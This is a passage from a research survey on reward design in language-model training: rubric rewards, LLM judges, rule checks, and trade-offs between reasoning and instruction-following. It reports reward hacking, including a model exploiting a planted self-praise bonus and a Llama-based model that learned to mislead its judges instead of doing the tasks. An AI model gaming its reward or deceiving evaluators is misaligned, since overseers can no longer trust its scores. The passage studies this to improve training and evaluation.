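The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include and only 9% to things it should avoid or get right. A rubric can list the facts that belong in an answer about a fever, but not every false or irrelevant statement a model might add. The trained model's answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is a correlation and that they didn't test the cause by changing the rubrics.

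The judges without rubrics could also be wrong, but they preferred the shorter answers here, and the usual worry about judges is that they overrate long ones.

### Damage that Arena-Hard did not register

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a reward to test whether judged benchmarks show this kind of damage. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise in the answer. They trained Qwen3 4B on instruction-following prompts and tested it on IFBench and Arena-Hard.

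| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Ordinary judge | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for a certain format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The model trained to praise itself scored almost ten points lower on IFBench than the one trained with the ordinary judge, yet it had the highest Arena-Hard score in the table. Self-praise may not have raised its Arena-Hard score, because most of the differences on that benchmark are within the margin of error, given several hundred prompts and scores near 10%. But a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have had no reason to reject that model.

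The model took very different amounts of time to start exploiting each bias. It began exploiting the bonus for certain words around step 116, the one for format around step 301 and the one for self-praise around step 478. It never learned to exploit a bonus for phrases of blessing on these prompts. Wang and colleagues found that a bias appeared sooner if, early in training, the favoured feature tended to appear in good answers. Training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers. A short training run can therefore look safe only because the model hasn't yet started exploiting the bias.

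### A model that deceived its judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that write out their reasoning before grading with judges that give only a grade. They trained small Qwen3 judges of both kinds to imitate the grades of GPT-OSS-120B, which served as the gold standard. After this training, the two kinds agreed with the gold standard about equally well on a fixed set of answers.

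Models trained with the non-reasoning judges as the reward showed the familiar pattern, in which the training judge's score rises while the gold-standard score falls. Models trained with the reasoning judges kept high scores on both. One of these, based on Llama 3.1 8B, won about 90% of comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard's second version, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

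When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the model had learned to mislead the judges instead of doing the tasks. Its answers misled the gold-standard judge, GPT-OSS-120B, as thoroughly as the training judge. They also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, so a panel of judges from several companies would be a better check. Even a stronger judge may miss some tricks, so someone still has to read a sample of the answers.

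### Judge rewards that also improved a ground-truth score

Training with a judge doesn't have to make a model less accurate. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 20,000 science questions, each with its own rubric, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then tested it on the multiple-choice benchmark GPQA Diamond. Both methods with question-specific rubrics beat the starting model. The best rubric method scored up to 7% higher in relative terms than training with a plain grade from 1 to 10, which is less than three percentage points for a model that gets around 35% of the questions right.

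GPQA is useful here because its scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. The same study reports a much larger gain, up to 31%, on HealthBench. But GPT-4o-mini both graded that test and supplied the training reward, so some of the gain may be over-optimisation of the kind Yang and colleagues later measured with the same judge.

The reward in this study also contained much ground truth. A stronger model had written the rubrics from reference answers, and the science questions matched GPQA's subjects. In a separate test on HealthBench, a model trained with a judge that gave plain grades scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and adding a rubric based on that answer raised it to 35.9%, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from the reference answer alone.

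*Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from answers to the reasoning behind them, combining a reward model's score for the final answer with a judge's checklist score for the reasoning. With GPT-4.1 as an outside judge, all five models tested did better when trained on this combined reward than on the reward model alone, by 8 to 11 points (wins minus losses). An outside judge's preference is better evidence than the training judge's, but it isn't evidence that the new answers are more often correct.

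### How far training on rule checks generalises

Rule checks avoid many of these problems because a confident tone doesn't affect, for example, a program's word count. But a model trained with them may learn to follow only the kinds of constraints it practised, rather than constraints in general. Pyatkin and colleagues tested this by training on IFEval's constraint types plus 29 new ones and then measuring performance on IFBench, whose types never appeared in training.

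The Tülu 3 model gained 19 points on IFBench, from 25.5 to 44.6, and 11 points on IFEval, but IFBench left more room to improve. Training removed 59% of the model's failures on IFEval and 26% of those on IFBench. By this measure, the skill carried over to IFBench, but the improvement there was somewhat less than half as large.

The gains from training carried over unevenly. On IFBench, the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1 for constraints about words, such as never using a word twice, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 for counting constraints.

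Variety in the training data made the biggest difference. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with fewer, even though IFBench's prompts have at most two. Drawing the constraints' numbers from a wider range than the test's worked as well as matching the test's range, and often better. When training used numbers entirely outside the test's range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences for a test with limits of 1 to 20, the IFEval score was consistently lower, so some of what the model learns is evidently tied to the particular values it saw in training.

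The choice of training method mattered more for familiar constraints than for new ones. Trained on the same prompts, the model scored 89.7 on IFEval with reinforcement learning and 79.7 with DPO. On IFBench, the scores were 30.6 and 29.3, a difference well within the margin of error for 300 prompts.

Scores on ground-truth tests changed little compared with the 12-point fall on AlpacaEval 2. GSM8K went from 84.3 to 83.2, MMLU from 68.7 to 66.4 and BIG-Bench Hard from 68.7 to 68.9. The model kept nearly all its knowledge and reasoning but became worse at giving people an answer they would want. DPO had the opposite effect on Llama 3 and Mistral in some of the experiments with UltraFeedback, where it raised judged scores but lowered mathematics scores.

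### Reasoning models that ignore constraints

Training with correct answers as the reward has produced the strongest reasoning models. This reward doesn't depend on whether the model follows instructions such as answering in Chinese or in under 500 words, so the model might get worse at following them.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark that tests whether reasoning models follow instructions while solving mathematics problems. Its 420 problems range from school exercises to competition questions, and each comes with one to three constraints that a program can check. The best of the 23 models tested, Qwen3 14B, met every constraint on 50.7% of the problems. Constraints also made most models worse at the mathematics. Qwen3 14B solved 71.4% of the problems without them and 64.3% with them.

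Across the 23 existing models that Fu and colleagues compared, better reasoners were generally much better at following constraints. The Spearman correlation between compliance and the share of problems solved without constraints is 0.84, calculated from their published scores. This contradicts their conclusion that models which reason better are often less obedient. Evidence for a trade-off has to come from how training changes a single model, which they tested in separate experiments. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

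| Training | Compliance on MathIF | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| The same fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with a small format reward | 14.5 | 24.8 |

Mathematics performance improved a great deal, but compliance fell. The largest fall came from supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by another model, QwQ-32B, and adding a reward for correct answers afterwards made almost no further difference. Reinforcement learning alone lowered compliance by 5.5 points, which is probably more than chance would produce on 420 problems. For three other starting models, it lowered compliance by less than two points each, well within the margin of error. Those models met all the constraints only about 10% of the time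 to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall.

### Longer reasoning

Fu and colleagues suspect that reasoning hurts compliance because it can put thousands of words between the instruction and the answer. In three models they examined, answers with longer reasoning broke more constraints. This is weak evidence, because models both reason longer and follow constraints less often on harder problems.

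Two interventions by Fu and colleagues give better evidence. In the first, they made a small model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. On school mathematics problems, the share of constraints it met fell steadily as they added more "Wait"s. In the second, they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3 32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The reminder came with extra text that interrupted the model's usual routine, which may account for some of that drop.

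In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, whose instructions each combine several dependent constraints. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering lowered nearly every score. Llama 3 8B's IFEval score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Sometimes a model planned the content carefully but missed a simple limit. Other times it added a helpful explanation that broke a rule, such as English notes in a reply that was meant to contain no English. The models' measured attention to the words of the constraint was also lower after reasoning.

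Most of these results concern prompting rather than training. The differences nearly disappear for models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its reasoning mode and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek's ordinary model V3 scored 85.2%, compared with 83.3% for its reasoning model R1. On ComplexBench, both gaps were under one point. The loss was largely avoidable for the other models too. Llama 3 8B recovered to 69.7% when a small classifier decided which instructions called for reasoning.

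### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user may also want to control how a model reasons, for instance to keep costs down or make the reasoning readable. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as a word limit or a required language. On average, the models complied 15.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the final answer. The best model, Qwen3 235B, complied 25.0% of the time in its reasoning and 78.7% in its answers.

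Results for individual instructions differed widely from the average. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model ever reasoned in capital letters or JSON when told to.

The 15.6% doesn't show a loss of ability, because a model that doesn't write out its reasoning has no score to compare it with, and there is little sign that these models ever learned to follow instructions about their reasoning. Fine-tuning on examples of compliant reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 11% to 27%, so models can be at least partly trained to follow such instructions.

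### Evidence against a general trade-off

On *Inverse IFEval*, the clearest counter-example from 2025, reasoning versions of Qwen3 beat the ordinary versions. The gap was especially large for instructions about unusual formats, where the 235-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 57.9 and the ordinary version 21.7. Reasoning may help when an instruction goes against a model's habits, because the model can identify the conflict before it starts its answer. A word limit on a mathematics answer involves no such conflict, and a model can easily lose track of it.

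Ren, He and colleagues (2025) showed in *Beyond the Trade-off* that a reasoning model can regain instruction-following ability without a stronger model to teach it. They used programs to check constraints such as word counts. For constraints that no program can check, such as imitating an author's style, they trained a small reward model on the reasoning model's own answers. When the reasoning model answers a request once with a constraint and once without it, the first answer probably meets the constraint and the second probably doesn't, so the pair needs no separate labelling. On a small human-labelled set, the reward model ranked answers as well as a purpose-built seven-billion-parameter judge and ran about 25 times as fast.

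They also included about 6,400 mathematics and science problems and rewarded correct answers. The seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 61.7 to 71.7 on IFEval, and its average over six reasoning and knowledge tests stayed at 52.0. Within that average, scores on two years of the AIME mathematics competition fell from 51.2 to 49.9 and from 38.7 to 36.0, while the score on a logic test rose from 69.5 to 71.9.

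The evidence on whether reasoning training affects compliance in 2026 models is only indirect. Zhu's July 2026 factor analysis placed IFBench next to GPQA, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models good at science are bad at following constraints. But the analysis compared finished models, whose developers presumably rewarded both skills. The training experiments described here all started from models released in 2025 or earlier. Settling the question would require comparing a 2026 model's compliance scores before and after its reasoning training.

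### Mixed rewards

In at least some experiments, each kind of reward worsened something it left out: rubrics reduced accuracy and concision, rule checks reduced answer quality, and rewarding correct answers reduced compliance with instructions. An obvious response is to reward more than one thing.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried this by adding a reward model's score $S$ to the rule-check reward $V$:

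$$F = \begin{cases} V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

An answer that passes the rule check gets a bonus if the reward model rates it above 7, which is about average, and a deduction otherwise. Being pleasant to read doesn't make up for failing the rule check.

| | Before | Rule checks only | Rule checks and reward model |
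|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The mixed reward prevented most of the fall on AlpacaEval, but it also reduced the gain on IFEval by more than half and the gain on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, by about three-quarters. This looks more like a compromise between two goals than a way of reaching both. A longer run might have recovered some of the lost gains, since the mixed run lasted 1,100 steps, compared with about 2,000 in the main experiments, and sampled fewer answers per prompt.

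The small format reward in the MathIF experiments involved a similar trade-off. The model received an extra 0.1 for separating its reasoning from its answer. This restored 4 of the 5.5 points of compliance that Qwen2.5 7B had lost, but the average mathematics score was 3.6 points lower than without the reward.

Ren and colleagues got the best result, with a ten-point gain in compliance and no loss on average. Their main ablations removed the rule checks or the gradual build-up of constraints but kept the mathematics and science problems, so it isn't clear how much those problems protected the model's reasoning. When they trained a stronger eight-billion-parameter model in the same way, its IFEval score rose from 79.7 to 87.1, but its score on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, fell from 7.6 to 7.1.
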